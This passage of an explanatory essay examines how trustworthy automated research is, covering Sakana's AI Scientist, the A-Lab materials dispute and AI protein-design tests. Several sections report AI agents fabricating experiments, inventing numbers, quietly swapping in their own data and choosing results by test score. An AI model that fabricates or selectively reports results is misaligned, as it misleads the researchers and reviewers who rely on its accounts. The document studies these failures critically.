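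The human authors in the comparison had presumably run most of the experiments they described, but a reviewer of AI-generated papers cannot assume this. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called BadScientist, in which agents wrote papers about experiments that never took place. AI review systems accepted up to 82% of these papers. Some of the reviewers raised doubts about a paper's integrity but still gave it a passing score. The agents in that test were trying to deceive, and the Automated Reviewer might have done better, but the result shows that a paper can score well even if its experiments were never run.

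### One paper out of three

The developers also submitted three of the system's papers to human reviewers at an ICLR 2025 workshop on methods that unexpectedly fail. The organisers agreed to the trial, and reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, and its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance. The other two fell below the threshold. The organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted the first paper, but the developers withdrew it, as they had planned to do with any AI-generated submission.

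The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, so about two out of three average papers would have been accepted. There would still be about a 22% chance of one or none being accepted, so the trial cannot show whether the system's papers were worse than the average submission. The developers thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

People had also chosen what to submit. For the successful paper, the team picked one of 25 ideas, one of 8 experimental attempts and one of 24 drafts. They discarded attempts if the code had errors or the experiment did not match the hypothesis. As they point out, the system would have produced the same paper without their selection, but somebody would still have had to find it among many weaker ones. The Automated Reviewer, with its usual prompt, rated all three papers below the standard for a conference. With a prompt adjusted for workshops,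 it passed only the one that the human reviewers liked, a result that picking one of the three at random would have given a third of the time.

The successful paper tested whether a penalty during training helps a neural network handle new arithmetic expressions, and reported that it did not. The developers examined the code and found that about 57% of the test questions also appeared in the training data, because the program had drawn both sets from the same random generator without checking for duplicates. A network that had memorised its training data could therefore answer more than half of the test, which left less room for the penalty to show any benefit. The workshop reviewers asked for a clearer rationale, other types of network and more tasks. The supplement's summary of their criticisms does not mention the overlap.

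### Do better models write better papers?

The developers generated papers with a range of models, from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had the Automated Reviewer score them. Papers from newer models tended to score higher, a trend that chance would very rarely produce. Sakana AI calls this "a clear scaling law" and expects future versions to be much more capable. Each data point is the average score of only three or six papers, based on three ideas.

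A higher score could mean that the experiments improved, that newer models write more polished papers about equally weak experiments, or that they write more like o4-mini. The last is a concern because Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favour models that make mistakes similar to their own. To separate the first two explanations, researchers could give several models the same experiment log and compare the scores of the resulting papers. If the newest model still scored highest, at least part of the trend would come from the writing.

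The developers also report that papers score higher when the system has a larger search budget. They generated six papers for each budget, reviewed each paper five times, and calculated the margin of error as if the 30 reviews were independent. But five reviews of one paper repeat the same misjudgments, so the trend is less certain than the margins suggest.

Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, used a different AI reviewer, DeepReviewer, to score papers by several systems. Version 1 of The AI Scientist averaged 3.30 and the newer version 2 averaged 2.75. Version 1 had the advantage of starting from human code, so version 2's lower score does not refute the claim of progress, but it does show that the trend may depend on which reviewer scores the papers.

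Better models probably produce better research, because they write more reliable code. But to measure this, someone would have to count how many of each model's findings hold up in a rerun or on new data.

### Five failures in twelve

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested version 1 of the AI Scientist with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They asked it to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. They supplied code and two ideas, and the system added ten more. It labelled all twelve as novel, although several were well known.

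Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven led to papers costing about $6 each, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers. One claimed energy savings because training time had fallen from 116 to 115 seconds, although memory use had gone up.

Another experiment ran without crashing but tested almost nothing. To measure a model's accuracy, researchers often split their data into a fixed number of parts and test the model on each part in turn. The new method was meant to save energy by using only as many parts as necessary. The experiment was supposed to compare 2, 3, 4 and 5 parts, but a mistake kept the number at 2. The system also did not rerun the standard method as a baseline, but its paper reported that the new method performed better. Beel and colleagues consider that impossible, because the new method can save energy but cannot outperform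 the original. The system's standard prompt may partly explain the missing baseline run, since it includes baseline results and a note that the model need not run the baseline again.

The system's own reviewer rejected all seven papers, but this is weak evidence that it can identify bad ones, because it also rejected nine of ten papers by people, half of which a conference had accepted. It rightly criticised the AI-generated papers for using a single small dataset but missed the wrong results. A revision in response to these reviews would have added a dataset without correcting the errors.

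This was a small test on one topic, and GPT-4o is now an old model. A later audit in *ScientistOne* (2026) covered 15 papers from version 2, though *ScientistOne* was also presenting a rival system. Of the 12 papers whose scores could be checked, only 5 had scores that could be reproduced. The code matched the described method in 5 of the 15 papers, and 10 of the 15 broke the rules of the task. All 159 references passed the check. For another system, DeepScientist, the scores were reproduced in 11 of 12 papers, but the code matched the described method in only 5 of 15, so a reproducible score can come from a different method than the one the paper describes.

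### How the system chooses which result to report

In *The more you automate, the less you see*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested version 2 of The AI Scientist and a similar system, Agent Laboratory, for four faults that can remain even when the code runs: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, reporting only flattering measures, and choosing which results to report after seeing the test scores. They invented a task, classifying strings of coloured shapes according to a rule, and made the data themselves, which let them control what an honest study would find.

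In the 2025 version of the study, The AI Scientist chose benchmarks from the easiest of five levels 47% of the time when it knew the best existing scores, compared with 18% when it did not. To test for the second fault, the researchers gave 20% or 30% of the test items wrong labels, so no honest method should score much above 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist reported at least 97% in 4 of 20 runs. In these runs it had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data of its own, which did not meet the researchers' definition of leakage. Its papers did not always disclose the replacement. The researchers found no clear evidence that either system chose measures to make its results look better.

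The fourth fault, choosing a method by its test score and then reporting that score, was the clearest. Machine learning researchers normally train a method on one part of their data, use a second part to choose between versions, and save a third, the test set, for one final measurement. If they choose the version with the best test score, that score will be too high, because luck helped the version come first. The workshop setup allowed 57 experiments per paper. If 57 methods all have a true accuracy of 70%, and each is tested on a different set of 1,000 questions, the best will score about 73% on average. If that method were tested again on new questions, it would score about 70%.

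To test whether the systems used test scores to choose between studies, Luo and colleagues gave each system sets of five finished studies, ranked in the same order on every score, and had it pick one. They then reversed the test scores, so that the study with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and repeated the choice. A system that ignored test scores would have chosen as before. The AI Scientist picked the study with the best training and validation scores in 82% of 200 trials before the reversal, but in only 31.5% after it. It never picked the study with the worst training and validation scores before the reversal, but picked it in 49% of trials afterward. Agent Laboratory showed the same bias more weakly, picking that study in 1% of trials before the reversal and 10% after.

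It is reasonable to prefer a good test score, since it is evidence that a method works on unfamiliar data. But it is an error to report the score that decided the choice as though it were a fresh measurement. An excellent test score alongside poor validation results should also make a researcher suspect a bug.

Jr. AI Scientist, which a team at the University of Tokyo built on version 2, has a similar bias in its stopping rule. It starts from a published paper and its code, and keeps changing the method until the new version beats the original, for up to 50 rounds. Like the gene researchers who tried several analyses, it has many chances to find a lucky result. If no change helps but each has a 5% chance of appearing to, 50 independent attempts would produce at least one apparent success 92% of the time, though in practice the attempts build on one another. If a paper describes only the last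 attempt, readers can't tell that there were others.

### What workflow records add

Luo and colleagues also tested whether an AI auditor could detect the four faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 studies, half of which had it, and asked a language model to identify those, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In their 2025 version, the auditor was right 51% of the time when given only the paper and 74% when also given the logs and code. Liu and colleagues report that these figures are 53.7% and 81.5% in the final version.

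The 2025 version also gives the two kinds of error separately. The auditor passed 53% of the studies that had the fault when it saw only the paper, and 22% when it had the records. Even with the records, it wrongly flagged 30% of the studies without the fault. If only one study in ten had the fault, about four in five of its warnings would be false alarms, so someone would have to check each one. The researchers had inserted some of the faults by hand, and faults that arise naturally may be easier or harder to find.

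Reviewers who see only the paper share a blind spot here for a different reason than in the earlier examples. Even if their training is entirely different, they all lack the information needed to detect the fault. If a paper reports one experiment and omits 56 others, reading it carefully won't reveal them. A more capable model, or one from another company, would have the same problem.

Miyai and colleagues found that their system's papers described additional experiments it had not run, despite instructions not to do this. They warn that such fabrications are hard to detect and that human reviewers could miss them. A reviewer who sees only the text cannot tell whether an experiment happened, because an invented account can read the same as a true one.

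The AI Scientist's developers considered giving their reviewer the experiment logs, but showed it only the finished paper to allow a fair comparison with human reviewers, who usually judge papers that way. That makes sense for measuring agreement with people, but it withholds the evidence that would expose these faults. By contrast, *FARS* (2026), which describes a system that generated 166 papers, asks reviewers to check each one against its code, logs and raw output, including for selective reporting.

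Records help only if they are complete and the model that writes the paper cannot edit them. The AI Scientist sensibly uses an ordinary program to launch the experiments and save their output. Even complete records support only a reproduction or a robustness check, not a replication.

### When a result decides what the paper claims

An experiment can run and still have little influence on the paper about it. The system may leave it out in favour of a better-looking run, attribute its result to a method the code did not use, or describe a failure as a success. The supplement to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* acknowledges that the system sometimes calls a negative result an improvement, and advises readers to treat the system's papers as hints rather than findings. A paper's claim depends on a result only if a different result would have changed the claim. That requires someone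 to set the measure, the data and the comparison in advance, and the system to report the outcome whatever it is.

The workshop paper seems to pass this test because it reported that its own idea had failed, although the workshop had asked for failures and the developers had written that theme into the prompts. A negative result from a system told to find an improvement would be stronger evidence.

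Some of the faults, such as crashes, invented numbers and misread output, have probably become rarer with newer models, because more capable models make these mistakes less often. In *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), agents looked for drug targets in simulated medical data and could request experiments to test their ideas. Claude Haiku 4.5 misread the format of the results in 9 of the 18 episodes where it received any, while the stronger Claude Opus 5 did so in none of 39. But across all the models tested, agents requested an experiment in only 40% of the episodes that gave them a budget for one.

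Invented results are harder to classify. In *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), Liu and colleagues tested agents in situations where they could not finish a task honestly, and 34% of 231 runs ended in failure or flawed output. They cite earlier log analyses that found agents replacing missing results with made-up data and carrying on as if the analysis had worked. Better models will get stuck less often, but a system that must always produce a paper gives them a reason to invent results whenever they are stuck.

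Other faults come from the design. Showing test scores to the model that selects results, stopping at the first improvement and hiding the logs from the reviewer would all bias the output even if the model made no programming errors. A more capable model might make the bias worse, because it can try more variants and find a flattering one sooner. It might also recognise the problem and set the test data aside, but The AI Scientist's design does not require it to.

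Changing a system's design can help even if its model stays the same. Developers could keep the test set out of the system's reach and have a separate program score the final method once. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sets the required comparisons for each stage and links every claim to its code and experiments. In the paper's audit, between 3.6% and 16.7% of the system's accepted claims did not match the evidence behind them, depending on the task and the type of evidence. Three other systems had higher mismatch rates in all nine comparisons.

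## The A-Lab: real experiments misread by software

The A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, works with real materials, whereas the AI Scientist's experiments are all computer programs. The A-Lab's robots mix powders and heat them in furnaces, where chemistry determines what forms, regardless of what a model predicted. But software identifies the product, and chemists have argued since 2023 about whether it did so correctly.

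The argument began with a 2023 *Nature* paper by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. It reported that in 17 days the A-Lab had made 41 "novel compounds" out of 58 it attempted, a success rate of 71%.

### How the laboratory worked

The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of crystal structures with computed energies. The team selected compounds that the calculations predicted to be stable or very nearly stable and that had no entry in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a large catalogue of known crystals. They also removed compositions that appeared in a handbook or in a collection of recipes extracted by software from more than 24,000 papers. That left 146 candidates that would survive in air, and the team picked 58 with readily available ingredients.

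For each target, a machine learning model trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of ingredients, based on what chemists had used for similar materials. A second model set the temperature. Robots then weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and placed it in an X-ray diffractometer. If the target made up half of the sample or less, another program used the results so far to suggest a better recipe. The A-Lab tried 355 recipes and counted 130 as successful.

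A diffractometer sends X-rays into a powder and records their intensity at each angle as they come out. Crystals produce sharp peaks. The angles of the peaks depend on the spacing between layers of atoms, and their heights depend on which atoms the layers contain. The A-Lab's software used a neural network to compare the measured pattern with simulated patterns for a list of candidate structures. It ran the network 100 times, each time with a random half of the connections switched off. It accepted the most common answer and used the share of runs that gave that answer as a measure of confidence. A second program then tested the answer by fitting the whole pattern.

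The 100 runs are a case of model agreement. They all used the same trained network, so agreement among them could show that an answer did not depend on a few of the network's connections, but not that the right structure was on the list.

### Ordered and disordered crystals

Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, criticised the analysis on social media soon after the paper came out. According to Chemistry World (2024), Leslie Schoop, a chemist at Princeton University, then asked him to work with her on a fuller examination. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is the resulting detailed critique. Its main objection concerns disorder.

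Atoms in a crystal occupy a repeating set of positions called sites. In table salt, sodium and chlorine each have their own sites. If potassium replaces some of the sodium, the two metals share the sodium sites at random. Chemists call such a crystal compositionally disordered, even though its sites still form a regular pattern. In an ordered crystal, each metal has its own sites. The difference can change a material's magnetic and electrical properties, so Leeman and colleagues insist that the two forms are different materials.

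One of the A-Lab's targets, a magnesium nickel oxide with the formula Mg₃NiO₄, shows how diffraction can tell the two forms apart. In the predicted, ordered structure, layers that contain both metals alternate with layers that contain only magnesium, so the arrangement repeats every 4.20 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). If the metals mix at random, all of these layers are the same on average, and the arrangement repeats every 2.10 ångströms. Bragg's law relates the repeat distance d to the angle θ of the first peak from these layers:

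λ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength of the X-rays, typically 1.54 ångströms. Diffractometers report 2θ, which is 21.1° for the ordered form and 43.0° for the disordered one. An ordered sample should therefore have an extra peak near 21.1°, but Leeman and colleagues found none in the A-Lab's pattern.

They concluded that the sample was an ordinary mixed crystal of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for years. Its repeating unit measured 4.203 ångströms, compared with 4.214 for pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 for pure nickel oxide. That is about a quarter of the way from the magnesium oxide value to the nickel oxide value, as expected if nickel fills a quarter of the metal sites. So the sample contained the right atoms in the right proportions, but not in the predicted arrangement.

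Order is often much harder to detect. In another target, MgTi₂NiO₆, it adds no peaks and only slightly changes the heights of existing ones. Elements with similar numbers of electrons, such as tin and antimony, also scatter X-rays almost identically, so swapping their atoms barely changes the pattern.

### Why a good fit proves little

Chemists usually test a proposed structure by Rietveld refinement, the step that the A-Lab's second program automated. They calculate the pattern that the structure, or a mixture of several, would produce. Then they adjust quantities such as the spacing of the atoms, the amount of each substance and the width of the peaks until the calculated curve is as close as possible to the measured one. A common measure of the remaining mismatch is

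R = √[Σ w(y_measured − y_calculated)² / Σ w(y_measured)²]

where y is the intensity at each angle and w gives more weight to the more precise measurements. A perfect fit has an R of 0.

Refinement adjusts a proposed structure but does not look for others that might fit equally well. A single score can also hide important details. Leeman and colleagues point out that missing a peak altogether can increase the mismatch by no more than getting the shapes of other peaks slightly wrong. Yet the missing peak may show that the whole structure is wrong. Less symmetrical structures also have more quantities to adjust, so they can fit better without being right.

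Bayes' rule shows what a good fit is worth when two structures have the same pattern:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the pattern if ordered) / (probability of the pattern if disordered)

Suppose a chemist starts by thinking the disordered form is four times as likely as the ordered one. If both forms would produce the measured pattern equally well, the fraction is 1 and the disordered form is still four times as likely, however closely the ordered structure fits.

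The critics therefore want researchers to rule out known materials first. A laboratory that heats three elements X, Y and Z to try to make XYZ should check whether the pattern could come from known compounds such as XY, XZ and YZ, from leftover ingredients or from contamination. It should claim a new compound only if that compound fits the pattern better than the known ones do. The ICSD has about 200,000 entries, so known compounds can often explain the pattern.

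The rule changed the interpretation of a barium zirconium tin oxide. The A-Lab's fit left several large peaks unexplained, but Leeman and colleagues accounted for all the obvious peaks with two of the starting materials and two known compounds.

### The critics' count

Leeman and colleagues examined 43 claimed compounds, the original 41 plus two that the A-Lab team had obtained by regrinding and reheating samples by hand. In seven of the 43, the target made up less than half of the sample. They sorted the problems with the other 36 into four types, and some compounds had more than one type.

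| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fit is too poor to support a conclusion | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The compound is correctly identified but already in the ICSD | 3 |

The third problem explains the critics' finding that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds. Five of these were lead antimony oxides in which another metal replaces some of the antimony. Chemists had described their disordered forms in 1985 and 1986, and all five are related to Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used. For one copper vanadate, an ordered structure would have produced an extra peak at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10°.

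By the critics' count, the A-Lab had made three of its 58 targets (5%) as predicted, and other researchers had already reported all three. The critics concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

Leeman and colleagues did not have the original measurements, so their critique relies on less precise patterns reconstructed from published plots. They do not claim that their fits are definitive, and for many compounds they suggested a known alternative without working out a full fit. They also say repeatedly that the predicted ordered compounds might still exist and that a different recipe might produce them. They argue that the evidence did not support the claims, and showing that a known material explains the pattern equally well is enough to establish this.

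They could make this case only because the A-Lab team had published the diffraction patterns and the structure files behind each fit. In those files, eight of the fitted structures differed from the predictions. Readers could not have seen this from the paper alone.

### One assumption in the prediction and the test

The Materials Project contains only ordered structures, because the standard method for computing a crystal's energy needs a whole atom at each site and cannot easily handle a site that is a quarter nickel and three quarters magnesium. Real crystals are often disordered, meaning that different elements share the same sites. *AI-Driven Expansion and Application of the Alexandria Database* (2025) used a machine learning model to estimate that 25% to 31% of the stable compounds in the Materials Project would be disordered in reality. It found a markedly higher rate in GNoME, Google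 DeepMind's database of predicted crystals.

This gap affected both the choice of targets and the interpretation of the results. If chemists had made only the disordered form of a compound, the ordered version in the Materials Project would have no match in the ICSD and would look new. To interpret the results, the team simulated each target's diffraction pattern from its Materials Project entry, so the software searched for the ordered structure. When a disordered product had almost the same pattern, the software would report that it had found the target.

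Some patterns did contradict the ordered structure, and the automated fit was poor. The team then refitted some of these by hand with a disordered version of the target, and still counted a success if the overall composition and crystal structure were the same. This is defensible if the goal is to make something close to the target, but it means the experiment could not count against the prediction that the atoms would be ordered, even when the measurement showed they were not.

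An experiment can thus rely on the assumption it is supposed to test. The A-Lab's problem was its list of possible answers, which came partly from the same database as the predictions. Nobody suggests that the robots did the wrong experiments. OPERA's short-pulse experiment had a similar weakness, since it collected new data through the same faulty cable. In the A-Lab, though, the shared part was an assumption about crystals, which nobody could find by checking the equipment.

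Yamazaki, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions*, call the reliance on ordered databases "a systematic blind spot". Their software takes an ordered structure and searches the ICSD for disordered crystals from which it could derive. The software or the earlier critique identified a known disordered relative for 22 of 35 A-Lab successes. For three compounds, the software found relatives where the critics had only suspected that one existed. This evidence does not depend on anyone's reading of the diffraction patterns, but it shows only that a known disordered compound exists, not that the A-Lab made it.

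The same mistake happened again with MatterGen, a Microsoft model that generates crystal structures. It proposed an ordered tantalum chromium oxide, but the laboratory that tried to make it got a disordered form instead. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* that chemists had already made the disordered form in 1971.

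### The authors' reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, responded to Palgrave in December 2023 with more data that he said confirmed the results. Chemistry World reports that he agreed a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, not what the best human could do.

In *Author Correction*, a formal correction published in *Nature* in 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that by "novel" they meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one target, a zinc chromium iron oxide, because it had been in the platform's training data by mistake. That left 40 reported successes. After refitting the X-ray diffraction patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 and judged the other four inconclusive, because diffraction alone could not distinguish the target from other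 known compounds. Outside reviewers assessed the new analysis.

| | Original paper, 2023 | Critique, 2024 | Correction, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 58 | 57 |
| Targets made | 41 (71%) | 3 (5%) | 36 (63%) |
| Does a disordered version count as a success? | Yes, in some cases | No | Yes |
| Compounds new to science | Most of the 41 | None | No claim |

The corrected paper, now called *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, states that the Materials Project represents every compound as ordered and that partly disordered versions count as successes. It also acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets.

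The correction describes the original claims of novelty as "subject to misinterpretation". This is generous, because the 2023 paper also stated that, to the team's knowledge, nobody had reported making 52 of the 58 targets before. That claim was about science, not just about the platform, and the corrected paper omits it.

But the team has a good case that the A-Lab did something useful. If its software had no access to the earlier reports, working out how to make a known compound is a fair test of its ability to plan a synthesis. A known compound may even be a better test than a new one, because chemists already know what the product should look like. The critics themselves call the robotics and recipe planning impressive.

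### What the two sides still dispute

The sides now largely agree about novelty, but not about what counts as making a target. Szymanski and colleagues point out that researchers who screen computed materials commonly use ordered structures to represent compounds that may turn out to be partly disordered. On that view, a sample with the right composition and framework is close enough to confirm the prediction. Leeman and colleagues reply that if a predicted compound differs from a known one only in the order of its atoms, the experiment has to show that order.

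A success rate can depend heavily on how success is defined. Di Gianluca and colleagues tried to make 34 compounds that public databases listed as stable or nearly so, by melting the elements together. They counted a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. Three of the 34 met this definition, which measures discovery. Also accepting known compounds and disordered versions would have raised the count to about 16, which is a valid count of successes but not of discoveries.

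The two sides also disagree about what the A-Lab's patterns show. The corrected paper says that in each of the 36 successes, a satisfactory fit requires including the target. Leeman and colleagues say that at least 40 of the 43 patterns support the opposite conclusion. Some of this conflict is only apparent, because one side can count a fit with a known disordered compound as the target while the other counts it as a rival explanation. But the critics also considered half of the 36 fits too poor to support any conclusion, and a looser definition of success does not resolve that objection.

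Both analyses are robustness checks on the original data, so they cannot add information that the diffraction patterns lack. It would help to measure which elements each part of a sample contains, as the critics recommend for any new material. Neutron diffraction would also help, because it can distinguish some metals that X-ray diffraction can barely tell apart. Another group, Yamamoto and colleagues, has done new laboratory work on at least one target, a barium sodium tantalum vanadium oxide. Leeman and colleagues report that the group found the oxide's atoms stacked differently than predicted.

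### A test with the same blind spot

In the earlier example, approval by ten reviewers left confidence at 91%, because they all missed the same tenth of false claims. A further test that passed only 5% of false claims raised confidence to 99.5%. But if the test passes exactly the false claims the reviewers missed, then of 200 claims, the 100 true ones and the same 10 false ones remain, and confidence stays near 91%. Repeating the test does not help, since the same 10 false claims pass each time.

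The A-Lab's experiments did catch other kinds of error. The lab rejected 17 of the 58 targets, in some cases because the database was wrong. Every attempt to make one lanthanum manganese oxide, La₅Mn₅O₁₆, produced a simpler and well-known one, LaMnO₃, which the database listed as very unstable. The team concluded that the computed energy of LaMnO₃ was probably wrong, and that with a more accurate value the target would no longer look stable. The same experiments could therefore expose a wrong energy but usually not a wrong assumption about order. A test's false pass rate can be low for one kind of mistake and close to 100% for another, and an average over all its results would hide the difference.

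The A-Lab's selection process probably made this blind spot larger. It filtered out known compounds, which removed ordered structures that chemists had already made but kept ordered versions of known disordered compounds. These ordered versions were also more likely to count as successes, because heating the right powders would readily produce the known disordered compound. If the critics are right, this one error affects 24 of the 36 claims they classified, a far larger share than the one in ten claims that were false in the example.

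Better software can reduce the problem if it tests rival explanations. *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches for every combination of known structures that fits a pattern well, and ranks them instead of reporting a single answer. Several of the program's developers, including Ceder, had worked on the A-Lab. If a chemist hopes to have made a new mixed crystal, for example, the program also tests whether a simple mixture of the known ingredients would explain the pattern. It is not designed to determine which atoms share a site, so those cases still require a person or another instrument.

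Di Gianluca and colleagues dealt with disorder more directly. They also used automated software, but they added a fully disordered version of every ordered candidate structure. Ten of their 34 samples fitted a disordered structure, with the predicted order either absent or impossible to confirm. In two of those ten, the predicted order involved iron and cobalt, which differ by a single electron. Ordering them would produce extra peaks at most 0.04% as high as the strongest one, too small to detect. For these two samples and a third, the ordered and disordered structures fitted equally well, and the team reported that either could be correct.

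## Closed-loop laboratories: what measurement rejected

The A-Lab dispute showed that connecting an AI system to a laboratory is not enough to make its claims trustworthy. Trust also depends on who proposed a claim, who measured it, how success was defined beforehand, how many proposals failed, and whether anyone outside the project repeated the result. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) likewise treats proposing an experiment, carrying it out and confirming the result as separate responsibilities. In 2026 Chalmers University of Technology, Google and OpenAI each reported laboratory tests of ideas from AI systems, and they divided these responsibilities differently.

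### Eve and the yeast

Eve is a robot scientist at Chalmers in Sweden. Ross King developed it for drug discovery. He and his colleagues have now added large language models and automated reasoning, software that derives conclusions from stated facts by logical rules. Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, describes its work on brewer's yeast. The researchers gave it information about the yeast's genome and metabolism, along with findings from earlier studies. The system picks questions, recommends experiments, evaluates the outcomes and revises its ideas. The study, *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, appeared in the *Journal of the Royal Society Interface*.

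Eve therefore both proposes ideas and interprets the results. Experiments on living yeast can show that a language model is wrong, but an error in the system's stored knowledge could affect both the hypothesis and the interpretation of the result. Wik mentions no replication by another group and does not state how many hypotheses the laboratory tested or confirmed, so the headline does not show how often the system is right.

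King's first robot scientist, Adam, also studied yeast, but within narrower limits. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, people engineered in advance its model of the organism, its laboratory tests and the range of hypotheses it could consider. This made success easier to define before an experiment, but Adam could not find an answer outside that range. Language models can suggest a much wider range of ideas, including more wrong ones, so a count of failures matters more for Eve than it did for Adam.

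### Gemini and a furnace

In August 2026 Google reported on an expanded version of its AI Co-Scientist, a team of agents built on the Gemini model that can now plan experiments, operate laboratory equipment and write papers. In tests summarised by the Japanese technology site TechFeed, the system worked alone in computer science and with scientists in biology, while people led the work on materials.

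In one materials experiment, the agents used a semi-automated furnace to look for a safer way to make a two-dimensional material, a crystal only one or a few atoms thick. Chemists could previously make it only by etching with hazardous chemicals. After 25 rounds of human feedback, the team obtained a layered structure close to the target, but it has not yet confirmed how the atoms are arranged. Much of the argument over the A-Lab's materials was also about how their atoms were arranged.

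The other materials experiment produced three kinds of thin semiconductor film at the first attempt. TechFeed does not say which measurement identified them, so it is hard to tell what result would have counted as a failure. A convincing test would use a measurement that distinguishes the intended film from materials likely to be mistaken for it, with the acceptable range fixed before the experiment began. Three successes are also too few to show that the method is reliable, since one that worked only 37% of the time would still succeed three times in a row about once in twenty.

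People can also affect the success rate by choosing which ideas to test in the laboratory. In an earlier test of Co-Scientist, the system suggested existing drugs and drug combinations for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* notes that expert scientists guided the work and prioritised the experiments. The tests, on cancer cells grown in the laboratory, are evidence for the ideas those scientists picked but provide little evidence about the untested ones, much as the one good workshop paper provided little evidence about the AI Scientist's other drafts.

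### OpenAI's 322 proteins

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, gives a clear count of failures and reports evidence that newly designed proteins bound to each of five targets. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and its shape and chemistry determine what it can attach to. GPT-6.2 designed minibinders, very small proteins meant to attach to a chosen spot on a larger one.

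The Chinese news report *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (凤凰网, 2026) describes the division of labour. GPT-6.2 worked from the three-dimensional structures of the targets. For the target IL-7Rα, it first proposed how the target and a designed protein might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would allow that fit. Specialised models supplied the final sequences and chose which candidates to test. A partner company, Onava, then made 322 of the proteins and found that 35 (10.9%) bound.

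Success varied widely by target. The Japanese site oaoage, in *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計* (2026), lists 18 binders for IL-17A, 8 for VEGF-A, 5 for PD-L1, 3 for IL-7Rα and only 1 for TrkA. More than half of the successes were for IL-17A, so the average is a poor guide to results on a new target.

All 322 designs had passed the computer selection. A pipeline that stopped there would have accepted 287 proteins that showed no binding, about eight for every one that did. Such a selection can still be useful, because designers expect many candidates to fail and use software to decide which are worth making. For comparison, 凤凰网 cites a 19% success rate from the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, though that was a separate experiment.

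The success rate was much higher when the model started from proteins that already bound. In a second experiment, the model redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and 128 of 182 new versions (70%) bound. Of 272 redesigned fragments of therapeutic antibodies, 179 (66%) still bound. These figures do not show how often the model can design a binder from scratch, because the starting proteins already had most of what binding requires.

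OpenAI also reports results that no laboratory has checked. On a benchmark for building a protein around a given structural feature, software judged that 43.7% of an unreleased internal model's designs met the requirements, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's. Measuring how often the software is wrong would require making the proteins. The gap between 43.7% and the 10.9% in the minibinder experiment does not measure this, because the task and the model both differ.

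### How a laboratory detects binding

News accounts of OpenAI's work give no confidence scores for individual designs. A similar project at Anthropic published both the scores and the measurements. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes how two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, designed proteins to bind to 16 targets. People chose the targets and wrote a 16,000-word protocol. Claude chose where on each target the proteins should attach, ran open-source design programs and delivered 30 ranked designs per target in each run.

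Two contract laboratories, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made the proteins exactly as delivered. They did not know which model had produced a sequence or how Claude had ranked it, and neither saw the other's data. One target gave no usable measurements. Of the 1,320 designs for the other fifteen, 354 (27%) bound. That is well above OpenAI's 10.9%, but Claude used specialised programs to create the shapes, whereas GPT-6.2 created them itself, and the targets and laboratories also differed.

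Both laboratories relied mainly on surface plasmon resonance. Staff fix the designed protein to a sensor and pass a solution of the target over it. Target molecules that attach change the way light reflects from the surface, and the signal rises in a curve. When plain liquid follows, they gradually detach and the signal falls. The laboratory repeats this at several concentrations. Once the signal has settled, the share of designed proteins with a target molecule attached is

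share occupied = C / (C + K_D)

Here C is the concentration of the target, and K_D, the dissociation constant, is the concentration at which half of the designed proteins are occupied. A lower K_D means tighter binding. Claude's best design for a human protein called RBX1 had a K_D of 3.9 nanomolar (a nanomolar is a billionth of a mole per litre). The winning entry in an earlier open competition had a K_D of 45 nanomolar when Adaptyv measured it on the same plate. With the target at 10 nanomolar, about 72% of Claude's protein would be occupied, compared with 18% of the competition winner.

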